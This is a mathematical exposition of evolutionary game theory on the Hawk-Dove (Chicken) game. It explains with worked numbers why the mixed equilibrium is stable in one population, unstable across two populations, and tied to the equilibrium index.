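In the running example, the resident's advantage is 9(2/3 − q)². Against a pure Hawk, the resident earns 1 on average, while another Hawk would earn 0. Against a pure Dove, the resident earns 13 on average, while another Dove would earn 9. Newcomers do worse than residents if they are too aggressive, because they crash into each other too often, or too timid, because they let residents take the prizes.

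These figures apply only to meetings with newcomers, so the residents' overall advantage is small while newcomers are rare. If one member in a hundred always plays Hawk, the residents average 4.96 points and the newcomers 4.95. But the residents stay ahead however common the newcomers become. If nine members in ten always play Hawk, the residents are ahead by 0.9 points.

### How the share of Hawks changes

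The ESS conditions compare two strategies at a time and do not describe how a population changes. Taylor and Jonker modeled this change in 1978, and later authors named their model the replicator dynamic. In its simplest form, each member of the population sticks to one action, and payoffs determine how fast the number of members playing each action grows, whether through offspring or imitation.

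Let s be the share of Hawks. If both groups grow at rates equal to their payoffs, the share of Hawks grows at a rate equal to the Hawks' payoff minus the group's average payoff. The group's average is itself part Hawk and part Dove, so Hawks exceed it by only (1 − s) times the gap between the two payoffs. That gap is (V − Cs)/2. Writing s′ for the rate at which s changes gives

s′ = ½ s(1 − s)(V − Cs),

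which in the running example is s(1 − s)(6 − 9s). The 3 points added to every payoff have dropped out, because they speed up the growth of both groups equally.

The share stops changing at three points: no Hawks, all Hawks, and V/C. King classifies them by how a small deviation behaves. A few Hawks among Doves multiply at the rate V/2, or 6 in the running example. A few Doves among Hawks multiply at the rate (C − V)/2, or 3. Near V/C, a deviation changes at the rate −V(C − V)/(2C), which is −2, so it shrinks. If the share drifts to 70 percent, Hawks earn 4.5 and Doves earn 4.8, and after one unit of time the share is back to about 67.1 percent. (In one unit of time, an advantage of one point multiplies the number of players of one action, relative to the other, by about 2.7.)

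A state is asymptotically stable if behaviour that starts close to it stays close and eventually returns to it. The mixed equilibrium is asymptotically stable, and the share converges to it from any starting point where both actions are present. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, prove the same for games with any number of actions, provided the ESS uses all of them. Their proof tracks a quantity that is largest at the equilibrium and rises over time everywhere else. In the running example, this quantity is s^(2/3) × (1 − s)^(1/3), and it grows at the proportional rate 9(2/3 − s)². This rate equals the resident's advantage from the ESS proof, so that advantage also measures how strongly the population moves back towards the equilibrium.

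This result holds even though most people do not change their behaviour in exact proportion to payoffs. Hawk earns more when the share of Hawks is below 2/3, and Dove earns more when it is above. Any rule that makes the action with the higher payoff more common therefore moves the share towards 2/3 from both sides. For example, suppose a few people at a time reconsider and choose the best reply to the current share. If everyone starts as a Dove, each person who reconsiders switches to Hawk until the share reaches 2/3, where neither action earns more. With only two actions, the share moves along a line, so it cannot circle around the equilibrium, and if it passes 2/3, the incentive reverses. In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, subjects moved close to this share under one-population matching.

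The argument does assume that the share changes in small steps and that people respond to current payoffs.

### Randomizers or fixed types

The ESS proof was about individuals who randomize, while the replicator equation described individuals who always play the same strategy. Both lead to a Hawk share of 2/3. An observer could tell the two cases apart by watching the same individual several times, but not just by counting Hawks and Doves.

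In *Evolutionary games*, Karev (2018) let each individual inherit its own probability of playing Hawk and tracked the distribution of these probabilities. Once their average is V/C, every individual earns the same, so selection stops. Any distribution with that average can persist. If V/C is 2/3, for example, everybody could play Hawk with probability 2/3, or two thirds could always play Hawk and one third never. Karev calls this "selection of everybody" because every type present at the start is still there at the end.

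The mixture does affect how quickly a group corrects itself. In Karev's model, the average changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap times the variance of the individual probabilities. A group with 70 percent pure Hawks and 30 percent pure Doves has a variance of 0.21. If instead half the members play Hawk with probability 0.6 and half with probability 0.8, the average is still 0.7 but the variance is only 0.01, so the correction begins 21 times more slowly. If all members play Hawk with probability exactly 0.7, the variance is zero and selection cannot change the average until a different type appears.

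Suppose a population contains fixed Hawks, fixed Doves and randomizers who play the equilibrium mix. In the running example, the population is in balance whenever there are twice as many fixed Hawks as fixed Doves, whatever the number of randomizers. Selection brings the population to one of these balanced states but does not favour any particular one. Which one it reaches depends on factors outside the basic model, such as chance in a finite population.

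Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, examined a series of models, ending with a finite Hawk-Dove population, and concluded that selection distinguishes randomizers from a mix of pure strategists, but in subtle ways. In their simulations, randomizers had an advantage, but their chance of taking over stayed well below certainty however large the population was. These results only partly support the argument that chance should favour randomizers and that they should almost certainly take over in a large population.

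Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) explain this mathematically in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*. In their model, pairs of individuals meet at random in a population of fixed size, and one member of each pair replaces the other. The member with the higher expected payoff is somewhat more likely to survive. They work out the case of fixed Hawks, fixed Doves and randomizers for a game with V/C = 1/2.

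Chance keeps moving the Hawk share away from its balance. Randomizers then earn more than the population average by C/2 times the square of the deviation, whether there are too many Hawks or too few. The deviations are smaller in a larger population, so this advantage shrinks, but the random changes in the numbers of each type shrink at the same pace. In a larger population, it therefore takes longer for one type to take over, but each type's probability of doing so stays the same. If the three types start in equal numbers, randomizers take over slightly more than half the time, compared with one third under chance alone. Simulations with a population of 2,000 matched the formula that Nunn and colleagues derived.

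In the longer run the odds favour randomizers more heavily. A single randomizer who appears among fixed Hawks and Doves has a small chance of taking over, roughly proportional to one over the population size, while a few fixed Hawks and Doves who appear among randomizers have almost no chance. If these were the only three possible types, Nunn and colleagues would expect randomizers to dominate.

Intermediate types, which play Hawk only some of the time, change this conclusion. If all types in the population play Hawk less often than the equilibrium requires, new types closer to the equilibrium replace those further away, and behaviour in a large population ends up very near the equilibrium mix. But if the population also contains pure Hawks, they already keep the average at V/C. Types closer to the equilibrium still have an advantage, but one so weak relative to chance that types far from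 it can survive in a population of any size. A mixture of two types on opposite sides of the equilibrium also lasts very long, because the time until one type disappears grows exponentially with population size. A field biologist who finds two thirds of contests fought in Hawk style therefore cannot conclude that individual animals randomize.

### Large steps and old information

The easiest way to destabilize the mixed equilibrium is to have everyone revise at once. Suppose that before each round all members choose the best reply to the previous round's share of Hawks. If 60 percent played Hawk last time, Hawk is the better action, so everybody plays it. In the next round everybody plays Dove, and the population keeps alternating between the two. Each member earns 0 in the Hawk rounds and 9 in the Dove rounds, an average of 4.5, which is even less than the 5 of the mixed equilibrium.

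The swings are smaller if fewer people revise. If one member in ten revises each round, the share can rise no higher than 70 percent before the incentive reverses and fall no lower than 60 percent, so it ends up moving between those two values. It never settles at 2/3, although an observer with a small sample might not notice.

In the replicator dynamic, stability depends on how much one round's payoffs change behaviour. There are several versions for separate rounds or generations, and they give different results. In one that King analyses, payoffs count offspring, and each action's share is multiplied by its payoff divided by the average payoff. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken is stable in this version. In the running example, each generation removes 40 percent of a small deviation, and the share never overshoots the equilibrium as long as no payoff is negative.

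Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, studied a different version, which adds the whole of s(1 − s) times the payoff gap to the share in a single step. Let h be the weight that behaviour gives to one round's payoffs, so that in the running example

next share = s + h × s(1 − s)(6 − 9s).

Near 2/3, each round multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2h. With h = 1/4, half the deviation remains after each round. With h = 3/4, the share overshoots 2/3 every round, but each deviation is about half the size of the previous one, so the share still converges. At h = 1, the factor is −1 and each overshoot is about as large as the deviation before it. When h is above 1, the equilibrium is unstable. With h = 1.1, for example, a share that starts at 60 percent settles into alternating between about 59 and 78 percent.

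Vilone and colleagues set the payoff from mutual yielding at 1 and the payoff from a crash at 0, and varied the other two. Once those two are large enough, the share alternates between two values. As they increase further, it cycles among four values and eventually moves chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start makes later shares unpredictable. In Chicken these chaotic shares remain between 0 and 1, so a real population could follow them. But in the range of payoffs that most studies use, the share always settles to a steady state. Dividing the running example's payoffs by 9 puts it inside that range, and the share then converges smoothly. Rescaling all payoffs does not affect a game's equilibrium, but under this rule it can affect whether the equilibrium is stable, because it changes how strongly people react to one round.

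*Periodic Orbit can be Evolutionarily Stable* (2021) argues that a stable cycle of this kind can count as evolutionarily stable if the game is treated as a repeated one. Over a full cycle, the rises and falls in the Hawk share cancel. Hawk and Dove therefore earn the same on average, as they do at equilibrium, when each round's payoffs are weighted by the chance that two randomly chosen members play different actions. The Hawk share in any particular round still need not be 2/3.

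Old information can cause cycles too, even when the share changes smoothly. Suppose that people imitate whichever action was earning more some time ago. With a delay of τ, the replicator equation becomes

s′(t) = s(t)(1 − s(t))(6 − 9s(t − τ)).

If d is a small deviation from 2/3, this is approximately d′(t) = −2d(t − τ). People keep abandoning Hawk after its share has fallen below 2/3 because they are responding to payoffs from when it was above 2/3. At the critical delay, the response lags by exactly a quarter of a cycle, and the oscillation neither grows nor fades. This oscillation has an angular frequency of 2 and thus a period of π, so the critical delay is π/4, or about 0.79 units of time. Without a delay, a deviation shrinks to 37 percent of its size in half a unit.

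Alboszta and Miękisz, in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*, credit the general formula to Tao and Wang (1997). For prize V and fight cost C, the critical delay is πC/(V(C − V)). Doubling both V and C leaves the equilibrium at 2/3 but halves the critical delay, because people react twice as strongly to the same deviation from equilibrium. *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017) extends the analysis to uncertain delays. Just beyond the critical average delay, the Hawk share settles into a regular cycle, which widens gradually as the delay increases.

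A delay between birth and maturity, by contrast, leaves the mixed equilibrium stable, however long the delay. Alboszta and Miękisz prove this in a second model, in which the offspring of past contests join the population only when they are old enough to compete. The share of Hawks among these newcomers depends on their parents' numbers and payoffs at the same past moment. If 70 percent of the parents were Hawks, they earned 4.5 each while the Doves earned 4.8, so about 68.6 percent of the offspring are Hawks. This lies between the parents' share and the equilibrium share of 2/3, and the same holds for any starting share. Adding such a generation, however late, therefore cannot carry the population past the equilibrium.

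The mixed equilibrium may not remain stable when births and deaths are modelled in more detail. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (2026) combines delayed maturation with limits on population size, and finds that the delay destabilises the equilibrium for some parameter values and leaves it unaffected for others.

### A best reply at only one point

Recent information can also be slightly wrong. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, ask whether a predicted mix would still be a best reply if the true state of the population differed slightly from the reported one. They call a state a state-robust equilibrium if its mix remains a best reply at every nearby state.

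The mixed equilibrium of Chicken fails this test because the slightest change in the Hawk share leaves only one best reply, which is also why it is not persistent. The pure states fail too, since a group of only Hawks or only Doves isn't in equilibrium. One-population Chicken therefore has no state-robust equilibrium. More generally, Sun and Guo show that a mixed state can pass only if all the actions it uses earn equal payoffs at every state in some neighbourhood of it. When payoffs are linear, as they are under random matching, this leaves only strict pure equilibria in almost every game.

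An ESS can fail a robustness test because the two concepts involve different comparisons. In the earlier population of randomizers in which one member in a hundred always plays Hawk, the overall Hawk share is 67 percent, and the average payoffs are as follows.

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always Hawk | 4.95 |
| Hawk with probability 2/3 | 4.96 |
| Always Dove | 4.98 |

The ESS conditions compare the residents with the newcomers who caused the disturbance, and the residents earn more, 4.96 to 4.95. State-robustness compares the residents with every possible strategy, including always playing Dove, which nobody in this population does. Always playing Dove would earn 4.98, so the residents' mix is no longer a best reply.

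The mixed equilibrium is stable here because it fails the second comparison. If the mix were still a best reply at 67 percent, Hawk and Dove would earn the same there, and nothing would bring the share back to 2/3. Sun and Guo do not present state-robustness as a test of dynamic stability, and for this game it would be a misleading one. It shows whether small errors create an incentive to change action, but not whether acting on that incentive makes the errors smaller or larger. In one population, people respond to a surplus of Hawks by switching to Dove, which reduces the surplus. When row and column players form separate populations, each population responds to the other's surplus instead, and the same equilibrium becomes a saddle point, which attracts from some directions and repels in others.

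## Two populations: why mixing is unstable

Suppose the row players and the column players form separate populations, and each row player meets only column players. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) gives the example of house buyers and house sellers. Hawks insist on a better price, and Doves accept a worse one to close the deal. With the payoffs of the running example, two thirds of each population playing Hawk is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer stable.

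### A small lead that grows

Let x be the share of Hawks among row players and y the share among column players. Row players' payoffs depend only on y, so Hawk earns them 6 − 9y more than Dove. For column players, the difference is 6 − 9x. The replicator dynamic then becomes a pair of coupled equations:

x′ = x(1 − x)(6 − 9y)

y′ = y(1 − y)(6 − 9x)

Both rates are zero at (2/3, 2/3). To see what happens nearby, write x = 2/3 + u and y = 2/3 + v, where u and v are small. Then x(1 − x) is close to 2/9 and 6 − 9y equals −9v, so to a good approximation

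u′ = −2v and v′ = −2u.

Adding these equations gives (u + v)′ = −2(u + v), and subtracting them gives (u − v)′ = +2(u − v). The rates −2 and +2 are the eigenvalues of the linearized system. The sum u + v, which measures how far the populations have moved in the same direction, shrinks to about 14 percent of its size in one unit of time. The difference u − v, which measures how far they have moved apart, grows to about 7.4 times its size in the same period. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point. For any prize V and fight cost C, the eigenvalues are plus and minus V(C − V)/(2C), so the gap between two populations grows as fast as a deviation in a single population shrinks.

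Suppose the share of Hawks among row players rises by chance to 70 percent, while the share among column players stays at two thirds. Row players still earn 5 from either action, so at first they have no reason to change. Column players now earn 4.8 from Dove and 4.5 from Hawk, and some of them switch to Dove. Hawk then becomes the better action for row players, more of them adopt it, and column players have even more reason to play Dove.

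| Time | Hawks among row players | Hawks among column players | Hawk's advantage for row players | Hawk's advantage for column players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 67% | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 78% | 54% | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 98% | 13% | 4.8 | −2.9 |

If both populations had risen to 70 percent, both would have returned to two thirds, just as a single population does.

Column players end up worse off, even though each one who switched to Dove earned more by switching. Their average payoff falls from 5 at the mixed equilibrium to 3 at the pure one, because the more of them play Dove, the safer it is for row players to play Hawk.

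Rare newcomers have the same effect. Suppose that one row player in a hundred always plays Hawk, one column player in a hundred always plays Dove, and everyone else randomizes with the equilibrium probabilities. The row newcomers earn 5.10 on average and the row residents 5.08, while the column newcomers earn 4.98 and the column residents 4.96. Each group of newcomers does better than the residents because the other group is present. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of extending the ESS to two populations. One requires residents to do better than newcomers in both populations, another requires them to do better in total across the two, and the most lenient requires them to do better in at least one. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken fails all three, because newcomers who deviate in opposite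 directions do better than residents in both populations.

### Where each starting point leads

Each possible state is a point in a square, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical. The lines x = 2/3 and y = 2/3 divide the square into four rectangles, which Oprea and colleagues use to work out which state behaviour moves towards.

In the bottom left rectangle, both shares are below two thirds, so Hawk earns more in both populations and both shares rise. In the top right rectangle, both shares are above two thirds, so both fall. Behaviour does not stay in either rectangle for long unless it is on a path that leads to the mixed equilibrium.

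Behaviour that enters either of the other two rectangles stays there. In the bottom right, more than two thirds of row players and fewer than two thirds of column players are Hawks, so the share of Hawks rises among row players and falls among column players. Behaviour could leave only through the left or top edge, but it moves away from both and converges to the corner where all row players are Hawks and all column players are Doves. The top left rectangle leads in the same way to the opposite pure equilibrium. Each of these two rectangles covers 2/9 of the square.

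Near the bottom right corner, the remaining row Doves die out at rate 6 and the remaining column Hawks at rate 3. These rates equal the payoffs that a row player and a column player would lose by deviating alone. The pure equilibria are therefore asymptotically stable. The corners where everyone plays Hawk or everyone plays Dove are unstable in every direction.

The rectangles alone do not show which pure equilibrium follows from a start outside the traps, but under the replicator dynamic, the population that starts with the larger share of Hawks ends up as the Hawks. The odds of Hawk among row players, x/(1 − x), grow at the proportional rate 6 − 9y, and the odds among column players grow at the rate 6 − 9x. The ratio of the row odds to the column odds therefore grows at the rate 9(x − y). If row players start with a larger share of Hawks, this ratio starts above 1 and keeps rising. The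 diagonal x = y is the boundary between the two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each pure equilibrium.

Suppose that 50 percent of row players and 49 percent of column players start as Hawks. After one unit of time the shares are 68 and 61 percent, after two they are 86 and 41 percent, and after three nearly all row players and 5 percent of column players are Hawks. The average of the two shares rises to between 65 and 66 percent, then falls back towards 50. Someone who saw only the early values of this average could easily conclude that behaviour was settling at the mixed equilibrium.

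### Other rules of adjustment

The two traps exist under any rule by which the action with the higher payoff in each population becomes more common. Oprea and colleagues prove that every starting point inside a trap then leads to that trap's pure equilibrium. A starting point outside the traps leads either into one of them or to the mixed equilibrium. The proof also assumes that behaviour does not slow to a halt while one action has a higher payoff. Arigapudi and colleagues credit Maynard Smith and Parker with the classic analysis in 1976, and Oprea and colleagues with the general result that almost every starting point leads to a pure equilibrium.

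The boundary between the basins does depend on the adjustment rule. Suppose the row and column populations again start with 50 and 49 percent Hawks, but column players adjust twice as fast. Both shares rise, and the column players' share passes two thirds first. The populations are then in the top left trap, so the column players end up as the Hawks even though they started with fewer. The population that starts with more Hawks is certain to end up as the Hawks only if both populations adjust in the same way.

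The choice of rule matters much more in some other games. In matching pennies, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so the populations circle the mixed equilibrium. Oprea and colleagues point out that knowing only that better-paid actions become more common is not enough to tell whether the path spirals inwards, spirals outwards or repeats itself. It repeats itself under the standard replicator dynamic, but Dubey and colleagues show that dividing each growth rate by the population's average payoff can make this kind of mixed equilibrium stable. In Chicken, both populations earn 5 at the mixed equilibrium, so the same change makes the eigenvalues −0.4 and +0.4, and the equilibrium is still a saddle point.

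Arigapudi and colleagues doubt that the prediction fits the housing market. It implies that every sale goes through and that either buyers as a group or sellers as a group take most of the gain. From casual observation, they think that bargaining often fails and that buyers and sellers usually share the gain fairly equally. They show that the prediction can reverse if people judge the other population from small samples, because the better-paid action then need not become more common.

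### One function for both kinds of matching

A single function explains why the same equilibrium is stable in one population and unstable in two:

P(x, y) = −3xy − 6(1 − x)(1 − y)

The product xy is the probability that two Hawks meet, and (1 − x)(1 − y) is the probability that two Doves meet. P therefore penalizes matching actions, with weights of 3 and 6 respectively because a player would gain those amounts by switching alone. If y stays fixed, P changes with x at the rate 6 − 9y, which is Hawk's advantage for row players. If x stays fixed, P changes with y at the rate 6 − 9x, which is Hawk's advantage for column players. A function whose slopes match the players' incentives is called a potential function.

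Whenever the better-paid action becomes more common in either population, P rises. Behaviour therefore climbs this function as if it were a landscape. The two pure equilibria are the peaks, where P is 0. P is −3 where everyone plays Hawk, −6 where everyone plays Dove, and −2 at the mixed equilibrium. In terms of the deviations u and v used above,

P = −2 − 9uv.

If both populations deviate from the mixed equilibrium by d in the same direction, P falls to −2 − 9d². If they deviate by d in opposite directions, P rises to −2 + 9d². The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of P, since P is at a maximum there when the populations deviate together and at a minimum when they deviate in opposite directions.

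With one population, x and y are the same number, so behaviour stays on the diagonal, which is the path between the valleys. Along it, P rises from −6 when there are no Hawks to −2 when two thirds are Hawks, then falls to −3 when all are. The mixed equilibrium is the highest point on the diagonal, so behaviour climbs to it and stays there. With two populations, behaviour can leave the diagonal and climb from the pass towards either peak.

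*Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) cites the result that every local maximum of a potential function is an equilibrium, and so is any other point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum. The mixed equilibrium satisfies these conditions because it is a saddle point, where the slope of the potential is zero. Its stability also depends on how the potential changes nearby and in which directions behaviour can move.

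### Chicken as a coordination game

P can also serve as each player's payoff in another game, where both get −3 when two Hawks meet, −6 when two Doves meet and 0 otherwise. A player who switches alone gains or loses exactly as much as in Chicken, so the replicator equations are the same. But in this game the players' interests coincide, and they only need to choose opposite actions. The conflict in Chicken over who gets 15 and who gets 3 doesn't appear in the equations because neither player can change who gets which by switching alone.

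Because the players now have roles, relabelling the column players' actions, as for the battle of the sexes, turns this into a familiar coordination game. Call the convention that row players stand firm and column players yield "row first". A row player follows it by playing Hawk and a column player by playing Dove. Let z = 1 − y be the share of column players who yield. The equations become

x′ = x(1 − x)(9z − 3)

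z′ = z(1 − z)(9x − 6).

Players in each population now have more reason to follow "row first" when more players in the other population follow it. Row players do better by following the convention once more than a third of column players do, and column players do better by following it once more than two thirds of row players do. The mixed equilibrium lies exactly at these two tipping points, where players in both populations do equally well whether or not they follow the convention.

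*Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) notes that any two-player game whose players want to choose different actions becomes a coordination game after such a swap. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) makes the same swap for Chicken and reports the same pattern of stable pure equilibria and an unstable mixed one. Dubey and colleagues cite a more general result for two populations with two actions each. Rescaling the payoffs, and adding constants that do not affect anyone's choice, turns every such game into one where the players' interests either coincide or are directly opposed. If their interests coincide, any equilibrium in which both populations mix is a saddle point. If they are opposed, behaviour circles around it. Chicken is in the first group, so its mixed equilibrium is a saddle point.

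### Meeting both groups

Many people deal both with members of their own group and with outsiders. Traders, for example, may bargain with neighbours from their village and also with visitors. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, let a fraction κ of each player's payoff come from meetings with the other population and the rest from meetings within the player's own. They assume that each player uses the same action in both kinds of meeting, perhaps because players cannot tell which group an opponent comes from. For row players, Hawk's advantage is then

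6 − 9[(1 − κ)x + κy].

When κ is 0, each group is a separate single population. When κ is 1, players meet only the other group. In the running example, the eigenvalues at the mixed equilibrium are −2 and 2(2κ − 1). The first again describes movements in the same direction, which always shrink. The second describes movements in opposite directions, which meetings within a group shrink at the rate 2(1 − κ) and meetings between groups enlarge at the rate 2κ. The mixed equilibrium is therefore unstable when κ is above one half, so that players meet the other group more often than their own. At one half, they meet both groups equally often, and the two groups are in effect one population with two labels. This threshold is the same whatever the prize and the fight cost.

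The pure equilibria become stable only when κ is above 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, one population plays only Hawk while the other still mixes. At κ = 0.6, one sixth of the more dovish population plays Hawk. If all of them played Dove, a lone Hawk among them would do better, because it would still win prizes from the Doves in its own group. The upper end of this middle range is V/C or 1 − V/C, whichever is larger, so the range disappears when C is twice V. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the model to all symmetric games with two actions per player and found ten regions with different sets of stable states.

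Networks can create a similar instability. *On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States* (Mocenni, Moraes and Santos, 2026) studies networks in which each point represents a subpopulation that meets only its neighbours, and considers states where some subpopulations use one action and others mix. If two mixing subpopulations are neighbours, the state is unstable because disturbances grow in some directions, though they shrink in others. If no mixing subpopulations are neighbours, there is a continuous range of steady states, and nothing pulls behaviour back to any particular one. Two-population Chicken, with two points and one link, is the smallest network in which two mixing subpopulations are neighbours.

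### How often mixing is stable in random games

In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) asked how often mixing is stable when the payoffs are random. They gave two populations two actions each, drew the payoffs independently from a normal distribution, and kept them fixed while behaviour changed. They derived the probability that an equilibrium exists in which both populations mix, and the probability that such an equilibrium exists and is asymptotically stable. They checked the results on a million simulated games for each type of matching.

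| Source of payoffs | Both-mix equilibrium exists | It exists and is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings between populations only | 1/4 | 0 |
| Meetings within populations only | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Both kinds of meeting | about 0.216 | about 0.054 |

Matching purely within populations and matching purely between them produce mixed equilibria equally often, but only matching within populations can make them stable. With matching between populations, neither population's payoffs depend on its own behaviour, so neither corrects its own deviations from equilibrium. The two eigenvalues therefore add up to zero. Either deviations grow in one direction as fast as they shrink in another, as in Chicken, or behaviour circles around the equilibrium without approaching it. Each case accounts for half of the equilibria, because reversing the signs of one population's payoffs turns one case into the other, and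 the reversed payoffs are equally likely.

When players are matched within their own population, each population plays a separate game. Half of these random games have a mixed equilibrium. Half of those equilibria are stable, as in one-population Chicken, and the rest are unstable, as in one-population coordination games. Each population therefore has a stable mix in 1/4 of cases, and both do in 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, of cases.

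The frequencies depend on how Song and colleagues drew the random numbers. When they drew the coefficients of the replicator equations directly instead of the payoffs, a both-mix equilibrium existed in only one twelfth of games with both kinds of meeting, though a quarter of these equilibria were still stable. The frequencies also do not estimate how often people or animals settle into mixing, because real conflicts do not have randomly drawn payoffs. The zero in the table does not depend on the distribution, because under the replicator dynamic no payoffs make a both-mix equilibrium asymptotically stable when two populations with two actions each meet only each other.

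## The index: a test that links refinement to dynamics

When each player has two actions, a square with a few arrows can show that two populations move away from the mixed equilibrium of Chicken. Larger games can rarely be drawn this way, and nobody knows exactly how people adjust. Game theorists can still recognise many unstable equilibria from the payoffs alone by calculating the index, a whole number attached to each equilibrium. In games without coincidental ties, the index is either +1 or −1. An equilibrium with index −1 is unstable under every smooth rule that moves players towards higher payoffs.

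### Counting crossings

Suppose that Row plans to play Hawk with probability x. Column learns this and chooses a best reply, and Row then chooses a best reply to that. In the running example, if x is below 2/3, Column replies with Hawk, so Row plays Dove. If x is above 2/3, Column replies with Dove, so Row plays Hawk. A graph of Row's final probability of Hawk against x therefore stays at 0 until x reaches 2/3, rises vertically to 1, and stays there. At an equilibrium Row has no reason to revise the plan, so the equilibria lie where the graph meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which happens at x = 0, 2/3 and 1.

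Rounding off the corners slightly turns the graph into a smooth curve that starts just above 0 and ends just below 1. From left to right, the curve crosses the diagonal downwards near 0, upwards near 2/3 and downwards again near 1. A downward crossing has index +1 and an upward crossing has index −1. McLennan introduces the index with a curve of this shape in *The Index +1 Principle* (2016).

The indices sum to +1 because a curve that stays inside the square must start on or above the diagonal and finish on or below it, so it crosses downwards once more than it crosses upwards. The number of equilibria is therefore odd if the curve never touches the diagonal without crossing it. A point where it only touches has index 0, and a slight shift of the curve can remove that point, but can only move a crossing.

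According to *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria* (Pahl, 2026), an equilibrium with a nonzero index stays close to some equilibrium of the game after any small change in the payoffs, and this robustness implies most of the properties that classical refinements require. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken passes the tests based on mistakes because its index is nonzero. The sign of the index doesn't affect those tests, but it does affect dynamic stability.

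For a smooth curve f, the index at a crossing is the sign of the slope of x − f(x). With more actions or players, f becomes a map whose fixed points are the equilibria, and the index is the sign of the determinant of the matrix of slopes of x − f(x). Many maps have the equilibria as their fixed points, but Govindan and colleagues cite a proof that all those that vary continuously with the payoffs give the same index. Coincidental ties can produce indices other than +1 and −1. Pahl proves that an isolated equilibrium in which three players all mix can have any whole number as its index, whereas with two players such an equilibrium can only have index +1 or −1.

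A strict equilibrium always has index +1. No player's best reply changes near it, so the curve is flat there and crosses the diagonal from above to below. Hawk-Dove and Dove-Hawk are both strict, so together they contribute +2. The indices of all the equilibria must sum to +1, so the mixed equilibrium must have index −1.

The index also limits which equilibria the Lemke-Howson algorithm can find. This algorithm, the standard method of computing equilibria in two-player games, follows a path from an artificial starting point to an equilibrium. Von Stengel's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) shows that the two ends of such a path have opposite indices. The starting point counts as −1, so the algorithm finds an equilibrium with index +1 and never the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, whose index is −1. Govindan and colleagues report that Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure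 also leads to equilibria with index +1. The procedure reached the mixed equilibrium in Chicken only because of an exact tie.

### The same equilibrium with the opposite sign

In a single population, the share s who play Hawk describes everybody's behaviour. The best reply is Hawk if s is below 2/3 and Dove if it is above. Its graph runs along the top of the square, drops at 2/3 and continues along the bottom. It crosses the diagonal once, downwards, so the mixed equilibrium has index +1. The sum rule gives the same answer because the mixed equilibrium is the only one a population without roles can reach, since the pure equilibria require the players to act differently.

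Du gives a formula for this one-population index, which comes from Balthasar (2009), in *Geometry and equilibria in bimatrix games*. Write one player's payoffs as a matrix, add a constant that makes all of them positive, and keep only the k actions that the equilibrium uses. Then

index = (−1)^(k − 1) × the sign of the determinant.

In the running example, adding 1 to each payoff is enough. Hawk then earns 1 against Hawk and 16 against Dove, while Dove earns 4 against Hawk and 10 against Dove. The determinant is 1 × 10 − 16 × 4 = −54. Since k is 2, the index is (−1) × (−1) = +1.

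For two separate players, Lloyd Shapley's 1974 formula uses the product of both players' determinants. Column's determinant is also −54, so the product is positive and the index is −1. The two determinants are equal in any symmetric game, so an isolated symmetric equilibrium in which both players mix two actions has a positive product and index −1 in the two-player reading. The one-population reading uses a single determinant, which is negative for Chicken and positive for a two-action coordination game. The coordination game's mixed equilibrium has index −1 in both readings.

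The two-player index is enough to show that Chicken has asymmetric equilibria, in which the players use different strategies. Hefti (2017) states that a symmetric game in which the index is well defined must have asymmetric equilibria if the indices of its symmetric equilibria do not sum to +1. In two-player games, asymmetric equilibria come in mirror-image pairs with equal indices, so each pair adds +2 or −2 to the total. Chicken's mixed equilibrium has index −1, so one pair with index +1 each brings the total to the required +1.

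### Why stability requires +1

*From evolutionary to strategic stability* (Demichelis and Ritzberger, 2003) links the index to dynamics. It shows that an isolated equilibrium has index +1 if it is asymptotically stable under at least one payoff-improving rule. Such a rule never moves a player's mixed strategy in a direction that lowers that player's expected payoff against the others' current strategies. In McLennan's version, the rule must also come to rest at the Nash equilibria and nowhere else. The replicator dynamic violates this condition because a population with no Hawks stays that way, but McLennan notes that a tiny adjustment to such a rule fixes the problem.

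By the theorem, if even one payoff-improving rule stabilises the equilibrium, the index is +1. So if the index is −1, no such rule can stabilise the equilibrium, whatever the populations' adjustment speeds and however those speeds vary.

Du sketches the reason with determinants, and two-population Chicken is a convenient case. With u and v again standing for the row and column populations' deviations from 2/3, Hawk's advantage is −9v for row players and −9u for column players. The matrix that turns deviations into payoff advantages is therefore

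B = (0, −9; −9, 0),

with a semicolon between its rows. Its determinant is −81.

Close to the equilibrium, a smooth adjustment rule turns deviations into movements through some matrix D, while B turns them into payoff advantages. If the rule is payoff-improving, the movement never points more than a right angle away from the payoff advantages. When neither D nor B has a zero determinant, this means that DB⁻¹, the matrix that takes payoff advantages to movements, never turns a vector by more than a right angle. Such a matrix cannot have a negative determinant, because it can be blended gradually into the identity matrix without the determinant passing through zero. D and B therefore have determinants of the same sign. In Chicken, the determinant of B is negative, so the determinant of D must be negative too.

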